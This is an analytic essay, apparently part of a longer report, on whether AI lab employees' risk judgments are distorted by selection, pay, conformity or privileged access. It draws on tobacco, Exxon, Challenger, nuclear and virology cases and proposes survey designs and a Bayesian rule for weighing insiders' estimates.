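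An odds ratio of 88 means that if 10% of independent authors called passive smoking harmless, about 91% of authors with industry ties would too. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the figure would still be 65%.

But the figure can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company that wants a favourable review can hire someone who already agrees with it. For example, P. N. Lee, whose book Law was reviewing, had argued for many years that passive smoking was harmless. The book didn't mention that Lee was also a consultant to the tobacco industry, and Lee may have formed the opinion before or after taking that work.

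The companies also influenced what evidence existed. From 1996 they cited the 16 Cities Study to argue that people breathe in less smoke at work than at home. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, traced the study's origins through internal documents. In a later exchange, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007), they report that it grew out of an industry plan to block a federal standard for smoke in workplaces, and that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds had substantial control over the research. The published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't, so even an unbiased reader could have reached the wrong conclusion. According to Barnes and colleagues, a proper analysis of the same data suggests that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers.

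### Oil

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming about as accurately as academic and government scientists did. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, four were too low and two were too high. On average, Exxon's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matches academic and government forecasts within the margin of error.

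These scientists worked for a company that stood to lose a great deal if governments restricted fossil fuels, yet that interest seems to have had little effect on their forecasts. This is probably partly because they were predicting something that anyone could later measure, published some of their results in scientific journals, and built most of their models with academics.

Exxon's leaders emphasized uncertainty in public, although the company's scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. A proprietary briefing containing one of their forecasts circulated widely among managers in 1982. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that "science is not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing the uncertainties in 2013.

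Supran and colleagues conclude that ExxonMobil worked to deny what it knew. The documents support this as an account of the company's public statements, but they don't show what Raymond thought. He may have misled people deliberately, or he may have convinced himself, using the remaining uncertainties as the justification that Kunda's theory says a motivated person needs. Two of the three researchers aren't neutral either, since they have given expert input in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. But anyone can repeat their comparison of the old graphs with the temperature record.

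Privileged access explains little of the public disagreement, because independent scientists had published results similar to Exxon's. An outsider would have been well informed by relying on Exxon's research papers rather than on its chief executive.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The same kind of split can occur over a single machine. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in an appendix called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

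NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was 39% if the engineers were right about the risk, and about one in a million if the managers were.

The managers and engineers worked on the same programme and could consult the same flight records, so neither secrecy nor the choice of employer explains a thousandfold gap. Feynman considered two explanations. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government funding, or they may have believed their own figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. If the second explanation is right, the more senior people had worse information about the danger. That would be a reason not to assume that senior staff at an AI lab know best, although Anthropic's senior staff are reportedly the most worried people there.

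Shuttles had also returned safely from earlier flights with damaged seals in their booster rockets, and officials wrongly took each return as a sign that the damage was acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th. Even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 would all be safe, so NASA's managers had less evidence for their confidence than they must have thought.

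### Nuclear power

*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* found that 428 plant employees thought a serious accident less likely than the public did and didn't see the hazards of their own work as a sizable problem. At two Swedish plants, employees rated the radiation risk of their jobs as about average among the risks they judged, and those who knew less about radiation thought it more dangerous.

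According to *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012), most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but rate medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as more risky. General optimism or loyalty to radiation technology would not produce this pattern, but knowledge could, and so could a stake in nuclear power specifically.

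Some of the difference between experts and the public in how they judge risk appears before anyone has a career to protect. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) describes a study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg of Swedish school students aged 18 and 19. Those preparing for degrees in science or technology worried much less about nuclear risks than the others, and this gap was larger than the one between men and women. Within the general population, the correlation between knowledge and perceived risk was only about 0.2, so differences in knowledge accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in people's ratings. Both findings suggest that many nuclear experts were already less worried about nuclear risks before their training.

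A Belgian study points the same way, but the work may also have influenced employees' views. *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (2015) compared new and experienced nuclear employees with members of the public who did and didn't have experience of radiological risks. Both groups of employees thought X-rays were riskier than an accident at a nuclear installation, while inexperienced members of the public thought the opposite. New employees therefore already shared the experienced employees' ranking when they started, perhaps because of their earlier education. But people with more experience of radiation also saw less risk in it, which could be because the work reassured them or because more nervous people left.

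Scientists' judgments of risk vary with their employer as well as their field. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more danger than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Hiring more physicists therefore can't fully explain why an employer's scientists see less danger. The employer may have attracted physicists who already saw less danger, or changed the views of those it hired.

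*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) gives figures for what appears to be the same sample of scientists and for four other groups in Colorado and New Mexico. The table shows how many saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk.

| Group | Transporting nuclear waste | Storing it permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Members of an environmental group | 71% | 69% |
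| General public | 65% | 56% |
| Members of business associations | 37% | 35% |
| Scientists | 28% | 25% |
| State legislators | 27% | 27% |

The legislators were as calm as the scientists, and the business people were nearly as calm, though most people in these two groups had no scientific training. If the survey had covered only scientists and the public, expertise would have looked like the obvious explanation for the gap.

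*From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) reports a later survey of 872 scientists and engineers at US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group long critical of the nuclear industry. Respondents chose between three models of how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm. In the linear model, harm is proportional to the dose. In the third, small doses do disproportionate harm.

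The threshold model is the least alarming, and 70% of the laboratory staff thought it the most likely to be correct, compared with 48% of the Union's members. Barke and colleagues expect selection, peer influence and perhaps the organisations' interests to contribute to such differences, but their survey can't show how much each contributes. It also compares two groups from opposite sides of a political fight, so the gap is larger than it would be between laboratory staff and ordinary scientists.

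When Barke and colleagues asked which model regulators should assume, about half of each group picked a more alarming one than they believed. People who worked at a nuclear laboratory may have tended to see less danger, but they were no less willing to err on the safe side.

It is not fully settled who was right. In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger, though some uncertainty remained. That conclusion contradicted the most common answer in both groups. Serious reactor accidents have been too rare to show whether plant staff or the public judged their probability better. Specialists have also disagreed widely with one another. Sjöberg mentions teams of experts whose first estimates of the chance of a failure at a nuclear plant differed by a factor of up to 50. The estimates converged once the teams saw each other's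 figures and analyses, either because they had learned from one another or because nobody wanted to be the outlier.

### Virology

In 2011 two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but seldom spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to know which genetic changes health officials should watch for, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Ron Fouchier, who led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, as calling the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" when he announced it.

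The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby thought such experiments were too dangerous to continue. Their *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) estimated the risk by multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that an infected worker starts a wider outbreak. Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) used the same method but adjusted the numbers for the safeguards in Rotterdam, where ten people had access to the facility.

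| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a year | 0.2% per laboratory | Below 0.0014% per worker |
| Sealed cabinets, training and other precautions | No adjustment | Divide by 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | Reduce by 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | No adjustment | Reduce by 80% |
| Chance that an infected worker spreads the virus | 5% to 60% | 5% to 60%, before adjustments |
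| Treated and vaccinated workers shed less virus | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | Divide by 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Divide by 2 |
| **Infections that spread, per laboratory** | **One in about 800 to 10,000 years** | **Less than one in 33 billion years** |

The upper ends of the two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Under the critics' assumptions, which Fouchier considers unrealistic, the consequences would be severe. If the virus infected 24% of the world's population, as some past pandemics did, and killed only 1% of those infected, about 17 million people would die.

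In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute nearly every adjustment. They call the factor of 10 arbitrary and find no data to support the factor of 100 for quarantine. They think clinical studies suggest that drugs and vaccines would make an infected worker at most five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Removing only these three factors from Fouchier's calculation changes the result from 33 billion years to about 330,000 years.

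They also think Fouchier's starting infection rate is too low. Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories reported no accidental infections with the viruses on an official list of dangerous agents. Fouchier took zero infections in 70,000 worker-years to mean a rate below 1 per 70,000 worker-years, but that record is statistically compatible with a rate up to three times as high. Many of the workers included in the total had permission to enter the laboratories but may have spent little time there. At one US government institute, staff had three known infections in 634,500 hours of work in high-containment laboratories, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

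Their most important objection is that the calculation leaves out some kinds of accident. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly thought it was harmless. The sending laboratory's sealed cabinets and vaccinated workers don't protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. Multiplying many small probabilities gives a reliable estimate only if the calculation covers the ways things can go wrong. If the yearly chance of a spreading accident that bypassed all the safeguards were even one in a million, it would be about 33,000 times the chance Fouchier calculated.

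Fouchier did have useful inside knowledge. The critics had worked from national averages, while Fouchier knew that staff in Rotterdam worked in pairs when handling animals, that the staff had plenty of antibodies in their blood, and that anyone exposed would be quarantined. But he acknowledged that no exact figures existed for how well these safeguards worked, so his inside knowledge gave him little advantage in estimating the large factors.

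The record also fits motivated reasoning, though it doesn't prove it. Fouchier stressed the virus's danger when presenting a discovery, but said it was probably harmless when defending the research programme. Lipsitch and Inglesby think the later denials seem designed to make the experiments look less risky rather than to report new evidence. They also point out that if results in ferrets are a poor guide to what happens in people, the virus is less dangerous, but the experiments are also less useful for predicting which natural viruses threaten people. Fouchier answers that scientists can still learn how airborne spread works from animal studies.

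Fouchier disclosed funding for this research and a related patent. The critics had also committed themselves publicly. Earlier in 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani had argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that a moderate-sized programme of such experiments would pose substantial risks to human life.

No such virus is known to have escaped and spread, but that is weak evidence for either side. Even if the critics' highest estimated rate were correct, ten laboratories working for ten years would have had an 89% chance of causing no such outbreak.

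*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that 39 of the researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause their work for 60 days, while defending its safety, and ended the pause only a year later. The US government then paused new funding for such experiments from October 2014 to December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The researchers' own pause was a response to public alarm that they mostly didn't share. So when an AI lab delays a model, its staff may be frightened, or they may just be responding to critics.

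### How far AI labs resemble these cases

The tobacco and oil companies denied a danger that their own people had described. The leaders of several AI labs publicly warn that AI could cause human extinction, so the accusation that insiders know the truth and hide it fits them poorly on that question. A lab that gives such warnings could still hide or be vague about narrower facts, such as how often its latest model misbehaves in tests or how much it speeds up research.

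Exxon's record also shows that a company's technical forecasts can be accurate while its public statements are misleading. But Exxon's scientists were forecasting a physical quantity with well-understood causes, so their success is a better reason to trust AI lab researchers' forecasts of the pace of AI progress than their estimates of extinction risk.

Nuclear power is a poor guide to whether AI labs attract people who are more or less worried about AI risk, because some people join AI labs to make AI safer. People who fear reactors rarely train to run them, and few would expect to make reactors safer by joining a company that builds them.

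An estimate of how often insiders are wrong would be too high if it were based on famous cases. People remember tobacco and oil because the companies behaved badly, and the space shuttle Challenger because it broke up. When an industry's staff say it is safe and turn out to be right, no inquiry follows to draw attention to the case.

Fouchier's case may be the closest to that of the AI leaders, because he first announced the danger of his own creation. He lowered his estimate of the danger when critics wanted the work to stop. The AI leaders have so far kept their high estimates while opposing a complete halt. If the same pressure is acting on them, it may instead affect their beliefs about other things, such as how well their safeguards work or whether anyone could stop the race.

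## Study designs that could separate the explanations

Records from older industries show what staff said and did, but seldom what they believed before they took the job. Researchers could still collect that evidence for AI labs, because many of the people who will work there in two years haven't applied yet.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Before hiring | After joining | When shares vest | After leaving | Private compared with public answers |
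|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Recruits already differ from similar people | No change | No change, though some people leave | No change | The same |
| Pay | May differ, if shares attract optimists | More careful in public | Franker, or more likely to leave | Franker, especially after selling | More worried in private |
| Motivated reasoning | No difference | Towards "I am right to work here" | Little change until they sell | Slowly back | Nearly the same, because they believe what they say |
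| Conformity | No difference | Towards the team's view | No change | Towards the new colleagues' view | Differ if people only voice the team's view |
| Privileged access | No difference | Either way, soon after seeing new results | No change | Keep what they learned, but learn less | The same, unless the evidence is confidential |

If someone's risk estimate falls after they join a lab, the cause could be motivated reasoning, conformity with colleagues who are relaxed about risk, or access to reassuring test results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the estimate changes again when the person sells their shares, changes teams or leaves.

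Vesting and selling equity should also have different effects. Employees have less reason to keep quiet once their equity vests, but they still have a reason to think well of the company until they sell.

### Asking the same people twice

The simplest design is to survey applicants before the lab decides whether to hire them, then survey those it hires again after they have worked there for a year or two. This avoids relying on people's memories of what they used to think.

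A survey at Harvard in March 2026 used this method. Nate Soares, president of the research institute MIRI, argued in a 13-minute talk that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. A moderator then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched 89 people's anonymous answers from before and after the event. Their mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

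People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If lab recruits are similar, an engineer with no settled opinion will change their estimate more than a safety researcher who has thought about extinction for years.

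The event lasted about an hour, so outside news probably didn't cause the rise. But there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares and the moderator also wrote the study. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys, and nobody asked them again a month later.

### People who accept offers and people who decline

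News can shift estimates of AI risk considerably over 18 months, so a study that follows recruits for that long needs a comparison group. People who turned down an offer from the same lab are a good one, because the lab also judged them good enough to hire. In a hypothetical study, both groups would estimate the risk when they receive the offer and again 18 months later.

| Group | At the offer | 18 months later | Change, in points |
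|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 14% | 11% | −3 |
| Declined | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| Accepted minus declined | +2 | −4 | −6 |

The final gap of −4 points combines +2 from selection and −6 from influence. Attrition adds nothing because the researchers keep surveying recruits who quit. A survey at the end would have shown only the −4, not that recruits started out more worried. A study that followed only the recruits would have shown a fall of 3 points, half the real effect, because it left out the rise that the news caused in everyone else.

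This calculation assumes that the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount if neither group had joined the lab. In that case, the recruits' average would have risen from 14% to 17%, but it is 11%, which is 6 points lower.

The assumption could fail because people who decline an offer take other jobs. Suppose a third of them joined a charity that campaigns about extinction and raised their estimates by 9 points, while the rest didn't change theirs. The group's average would still rise by 3 points, but the charity would have caused the whole rise, and the lab's true effect would be −3 points. If many of the people who declined joined another lab instead, the study would mostly measure the difference between two labs' effects.

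People may also accept or decline an offer because their views are already changing. Someone who has been growing less worried for a year is more likely to accept, and may keep growing less worried wherever they work. Researchers could check for this by surveying applicants twice before the offer, perhaps six months apart. If the two groups' views were already diverging, some or all of the −6 would be a continuation of that trend.

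Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2023), in *Women's colleges and economics major choice*, made a similar comparison among women admitted to Wellesley College. Those who enrolled were 7.2 percentage points more likely to get an economics degree than those who went elsewhere, nearly twice the rate. The women who enrolled had weaker maths skills and less interest in maths-related subjects to begin with, so Butcher and colleagues think the college's true effect was probably at least that large. In the lab example, knowing how the groups differed at the start would likewise help researchers judge whether the result overstates or understates the lab's effect.

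### Does economics make students selfish?

Economists have argued for decades about whether their courses attract selfish students or make students selfish. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had pairs of students play a game for real money. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. The table shows how often students defected when they couldn't make promises beforehand.

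| Students | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Everyone else | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Difference, in points | 20.0 | 29.8 |

These were different students, not the same students at two dates, so we can't simply attribute 20 points of the final gap to selection and about 10 to influence. Some of the younger economics majors had presumably already taken economics courses, so part of the 20 points could be influence. Part of the final gap could also be attrition, if cooperative students switched from economics to other subjects.

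Frank and colleagues also surveyed the same students twice, in September and December. They asked whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether they would report the error if a supplier sent ten computers but charged for nine. The share of students whose answers became less honest was largest in an economics class whose teacher stressed game theory, smaller in another economics class, and smallest in an astronomy class. The two economics classes had given almost the same answers in September, so the difference between them in December probably wasn't due to which students had chosen each class.

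Those answers were about hypothetical envelopes. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left real envelopes containing cash in classrooms, and economics students returned more of them than other students did. Lab staff's survey answers could also differ from their behaviour, so it would help to record behaviour too, such as whether they sell their shares when they can.

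*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) used records of donations by students at the University of Washington. When students registered for classes each quarter, they could give $3 to a left-leaning activist group and $3 to a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. Bauman's newspaper article, quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that about 5% of economics majors gave to the first group in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the second group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

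Bauman and Rose used records showing when each of 8,743 students took economics. They found that economics majors were less generous because less generous students chose the major, not because the courses changed them. Students in other subjects, however, gave less after taking economics. Working at a lab might similarly have little effect on researchers who joined with strong views about AI and more effect on recruiters or accountants who had none, a difference that a single average for the whole company would hide.

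People can give less without being selfish. On his website, Stand-Up Economist, Bauman accepts that students may have stopped giving because they came to think the groups' causes were bad, though he finds this harder to believe of the tuition group. A study of lab staff would have the same problem, since it could show that the job lowered people's risk estimates without showing whether the new estimates were less accurate.

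*Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) is the most useful model for separating the kinds of influence. It uses surveys of about 300,000 American students who gave their political views on entering college and again on graduating. Liberal students tended to choose more left-leaning subjects, which is a selection effect. Among students who started with similar views and plans, studying economics or business moved them to the right compared with studying the natural sciences, and studying the humanities or social sciences moved them to the left.

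Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer then tested whether the effect came from fellow students, expected earnings or teaching, which resemble conformity, pay and information at a lab. When the political mix of students on a course changed from year to year, individual students' views didn't change with it, so fellow students explained at most a tenth of the effect. Differences in expected earnings didn't matter either. But students in departments with more left-leaning teachers moved further left, which suggests that teaching was the main cause. Researchers could do the same at a lab by comparing teams whose members hold different views, or employees hired in years with very different share grants. They would have far fewer people to study, though, and colleagues may influence each other more than classmates do.

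### Following students into finance

A study can also begin before anyone applies for a job. Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry*, tested 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt in 2013. Another player could send each student money, which the experimenters tripled, and the student then chose how much to send back. More than six years later, the researchers reached 86% of the students and asked where they worked. Those whose first permanent job was in finance had returned an average of 14.8% of the money, compared with 22.7% for the others.

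The students played the game years before taking these jobs, so the jobs can't have caused the difference. Gill and colleagues could also separate who wanted to work in finance from who got in. Among the 83 students most eager for a career in finance, those who started one had returned 11.7%, and those who ended up elsewhere had returned 20.8%. Either employers preferred the less trustworthy applicants, perhaps without meaning to, or the more trustworthy ones changed their minds. The published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry* (2023), adds that students eager to work in finance were also less willing to cooperate.

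The students played the game only once, so the study can't show whether working in finance changed them. Having them play again in 2020 would have tested that. Gill and colleagues mention a different test, in which bankers reminded of their work cheated more than bankers reminded of their private lives, though later studies found mixed results. Researchers surveying lab staff could easily try this by asking half of them about their job just before the question on extinction, and the other half just after it.

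### Just above and just below the hiring bar

Teach For America places graduates as teachers in poor American schools for two years. Since 2007 it has given each finalist a score and admitted those above a cut-off. Finalists just above the cut-off are probably very similar to those just below it, so a sharp difference in their later beliefs is probably due to the programme.

In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, Mo and Conn (2018) surveyed more than 32,000 applicants in this way. Those who had taught were more likely to think that American society is unfair and that poverty isn't the fault of the poor. In *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education*, Conn, Lovison and Mo (2022) used the same cut-off to study views on education policy, partly because critics worried that the organisation's alumni spread one view of how to fix schools. Outsiders have a similar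 worry about the labs.

For a lab, the calculation would need to account for people who pass the hiring bar but turn the job down, and people who fail but get in later. Suppose 80% of the people just above the bar end up working there, and 20% of those just below it do. If the first group's average risk estimate is 3 points lower than the second's, the job lowers risk estimates by 3 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or 5 points.

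This method doesn't depend on why people accept or decline, which is its main advantage over the previous design. But it measures the effect only on borderline candidates, who may be easier to influence than a famous researcher whom every lab wants. Rejection may also change people's opinion of the lab. The method also requires the lab to score its candidates and keep to a cut-off. A lab that doesn't do this could instead draw lots among candidates it can't choose between.

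### Vesting dates and early access

Vesting dates make it possible to study the effect of money separately from the rest of the job. An engineer's colleagues and access to models are the same the day after their shares vest as the day before. Vesting dates also differ from person to person, so if many engineers become more critical of their employer just after their own date, money had probably been holding them back. Finding no such change would be weaker evidence that money has no effect, because people know the date long in advance and may start thinking like someone who is free to leave months before it arrives.

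The selling restrictions on Anthropic's shares are due to end by spring 2027. That would be a larger change, but it will affect most of the staff within a few months, so researchers would need to compare them with staff elsewhere, such as at OpenAI if it is still private. Comparing Anthropic employees who sell with those who don't would be less reliable, since worried employees have more reason to sell.

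Access is easier to study, because labs often let some employees use a new model before others. If a lab chose the first group at random, both groups would have the same employer and kind of pay, and would differ only in what they had seen. Researchers should ask separately how soon powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. The early group will talk to the others, which would make the effect look too small, so it would be better to choose whole teams at random than individuals.

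Outside evaluators allow another comparison because they can have access without owning shares. METR could record its staff's risk estimates before they start work inside Anthropic and compare them with those of colleagues who stay outside. But only six METR employees have that access so far. Many of Anthropic's recruiters, by contrast, own shares but have little to do with unreleased models.

### Hiding individual answers

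Staff may not answer even an anonymous survey honestly if they suspect that their employer can identify them. A list experiment avoids this by asking people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A random half of the respondents see an extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts is the share of people for whom that statement is true.

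*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives an example from Kenya's 2007 election. The control group saw four harmless statements, such as having met a politician, and reported how many applied to them, 1.73 on average. Another group saw the same four plus a statement about voting for someone because that person had given them money, and reported 1.96 on average. The difference implies that about 23% had sold their votes, more than admitted it when asked directly.

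For a lab, the extra statement could be "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction". If the list implied that 40% of staff agreed, but only 25% said so when asked directly, many would be hiding their worry. At a lab where staff are expected to worry, the share who agreed when asked directly might instead be higher than the list implied.

But the other statements add a lot of noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 500 respondents, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Even with 2,000 people, the method would reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it were larger than 20 points.

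Direct questions may also be less biased than researchers fear. Blair and colleagues compared them with list experiments from three decades of research and found that the bias was typically under 10 percentage points. It arises when respondents think that someone who matters to them could learn their answer, would prefer a different one, and could punish them for it. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question is more accurate than a list experiment unless the bias is above about 5.5 points. Most labs would therefore learn more from a direct question in a confidential survey run by an outside university.

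### Obstacles

Surveying the same people twice requires fewer participants, because lasting differences between individuals cancel out. If risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and each person's two answers correlate at 0.8, about 160 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect, compared with nearly 400 for a single survey. The six-point effect in the example would need about 70 in each group. A large, fast-growing lab could supply enough participants within months, but a safety team couldn't, and a comparison of teams with different views would also have too few.

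Confidentiality is harder to protect in a study that follows people for years, because someone has to connect each person's earlier and later answers. Gill and colleagues matched anonymised CVs and kept different parts of the data with different researchers. This would work less well at a lab, where a job title and a starting date may be enough to identify someone. An outside body could hold the key that links each person's answers and publish no averages for groups smaller than, say, 20. Staff may also be unable to explain why their estimate changed without describing an unreleased model, but they could still report the new estimate.

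Several of the designs need the lab's consent because only the lab has records of who declined an offer or narrowly missed getting one. Research on Teach For America likewise depended on the organization supplying its admission scores. A lab might refuse, or agree and then try to block publication of an embarrassing result. Researchers could reduce the risk of suppression by publishing their plan in advance and getting the lab to agree, before the first survey, to give up any veto.

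Without needing permission, researchers could survey a few thousand PhD students in AI every year and see who joins a lab, as Gill and colleagues did with future bankers. The study would take several years to produce results, but it would record people's views before the prospect of a lab job had started to change them.

News can change both groups' estimates at once, so the groups have to be surveyed at the same time. Even then, news can hide a real effect of access to internal results. Suppose an alarming result raises recruits' estimates in January and the lab publishes it in June. A survey in December might find no difference between the groups, even though the recruits learned of the result five months earlier. Short surveys every month or two would detect this effect better than two long ones 18 months apart.

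## How much weight outsiders should give insiders

The best of these studies would take years, so a legislator who votes on an AI bill next spring will have to decide how far to trust lab staff before the results are in. Outsiders can move their estimates part of the way towards an insider's, and further on some questions than on others.

### What insiders know, and what may distort it

Insiders have technical skill, daily experience of the models and early access to results. Many academics have the same technical training, so most of the insiders' advantage comes from what they see. Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) estimates this advantage by asking how far ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a frontier lab. Shlegeris's answer was about two and a half months, and lab staff gave similar answers.

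That figure is for a researcher who already talks to lab staff all the time, so a member of Congress would gain more. It also dates from May 2026. Shlegeris thought insiders' advantage was small partly because competition forced labs to release models quickly, and he expected it to grow if one lab pulled ahead and didn't release its best models. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models may already have increased that advantage.

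Outsiders can gauge how much an insider's private information matters by checking how much their own risk estimates change over time. Suppose insiders learn of developments about three months early, and an outsider's estimate has rarely moved by more than three points in any three months. If an insider's estimate is 20 points higher, private information probably explains only a small part of the gap. The two must also be interpreting shared evidence differently, and either could be wrong.

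Brookings' *Researchers united* argues for listening to lab researchers more than to their chief executives, because researchers are closest to the technology, have less ego at stake in changing their minds and have less incentive to maximise the share price. The last reason is weaker for employees who own millions of dollars in shares.

The case against deferring to insiders is that they have money and pride at stake, share a culture, and chose to work at a lab. That choice could skew their views as a group even if none of them were biased, through the unilateralist's curse, in which the people who act tend to be those whose honest estimates of the risk are too low. An outsider therefore can't correct for it by finding an honest insider.

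### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who can't judge a subject should choose between experts who disagree about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
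- their track records

Laypeople can't check most of an expert's technical claims, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that smooth answers can also come from coaching. Laypeople can also understand some important claims without expertise, such as Hubinger's concession that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence yet, even if they can't tell whether an alignment method would work on it.

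A layperson can learn more from experts' interests than from their qualifications, since both lab researchers and their academic critics are qualified. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that affects a whole research community is harder to detect, because the other experts a layperson might consult share it. Goldman's example is a field that habitually exaggerates its evidence to win funding, and the same could happen at a lab or at a charity that campaigns about AI risk.

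Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. For example, few people can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can already check some claims about AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the LEAP panel of experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81%, while the least optimistic quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. One result can't settle who forecasts better, but laypeople can compare forecasts with many such results without learning the mathematics.

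Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for extinction. If someone predicts that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years and is right, nobody will be left to confirm it. If someone puts the chance at 10%, ten safe years would hardly count against the estimate.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, argues that laypeople won't reliably reach better-justified beliefs either by assessing the experts or by trying to settle the issue themselves. That is a reason to act cautiously when experts disagree, but legislators still have to vote on the issue.

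### A rule for moving part of the way

Goldman's tests don't say how far to move. A simple version of Bayes' rule does, if we write each probability p as log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose that, in log-odds:

insider's report = truth + noise + bias

"Truth" here means the estimate that someone would reach with all the existing evidence and no mistakes. Noise is an individual's own error, which differs from one insider to the next. Bias is any error that insiders share, whether it comes from money, culture or selection. The outsider doesn't know its size or direction, only roughly how large it is likely to be. If all three uncertainties follow bell curves, the outsider should move as follows:

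new estimate = old estimate + w × (report − old estimate)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance + bias variance)

The prior variance measures how unsure the outsider was to begin with. An outsider who puts the risk at 10% (−2.20 in log-odds) with a prior variance of 1 thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the truth lies between 4% and 23%. If an insider then says 30% (−0.85), the gap between them is 1.35 in log-odds. The noise variance in this example is 0.5.

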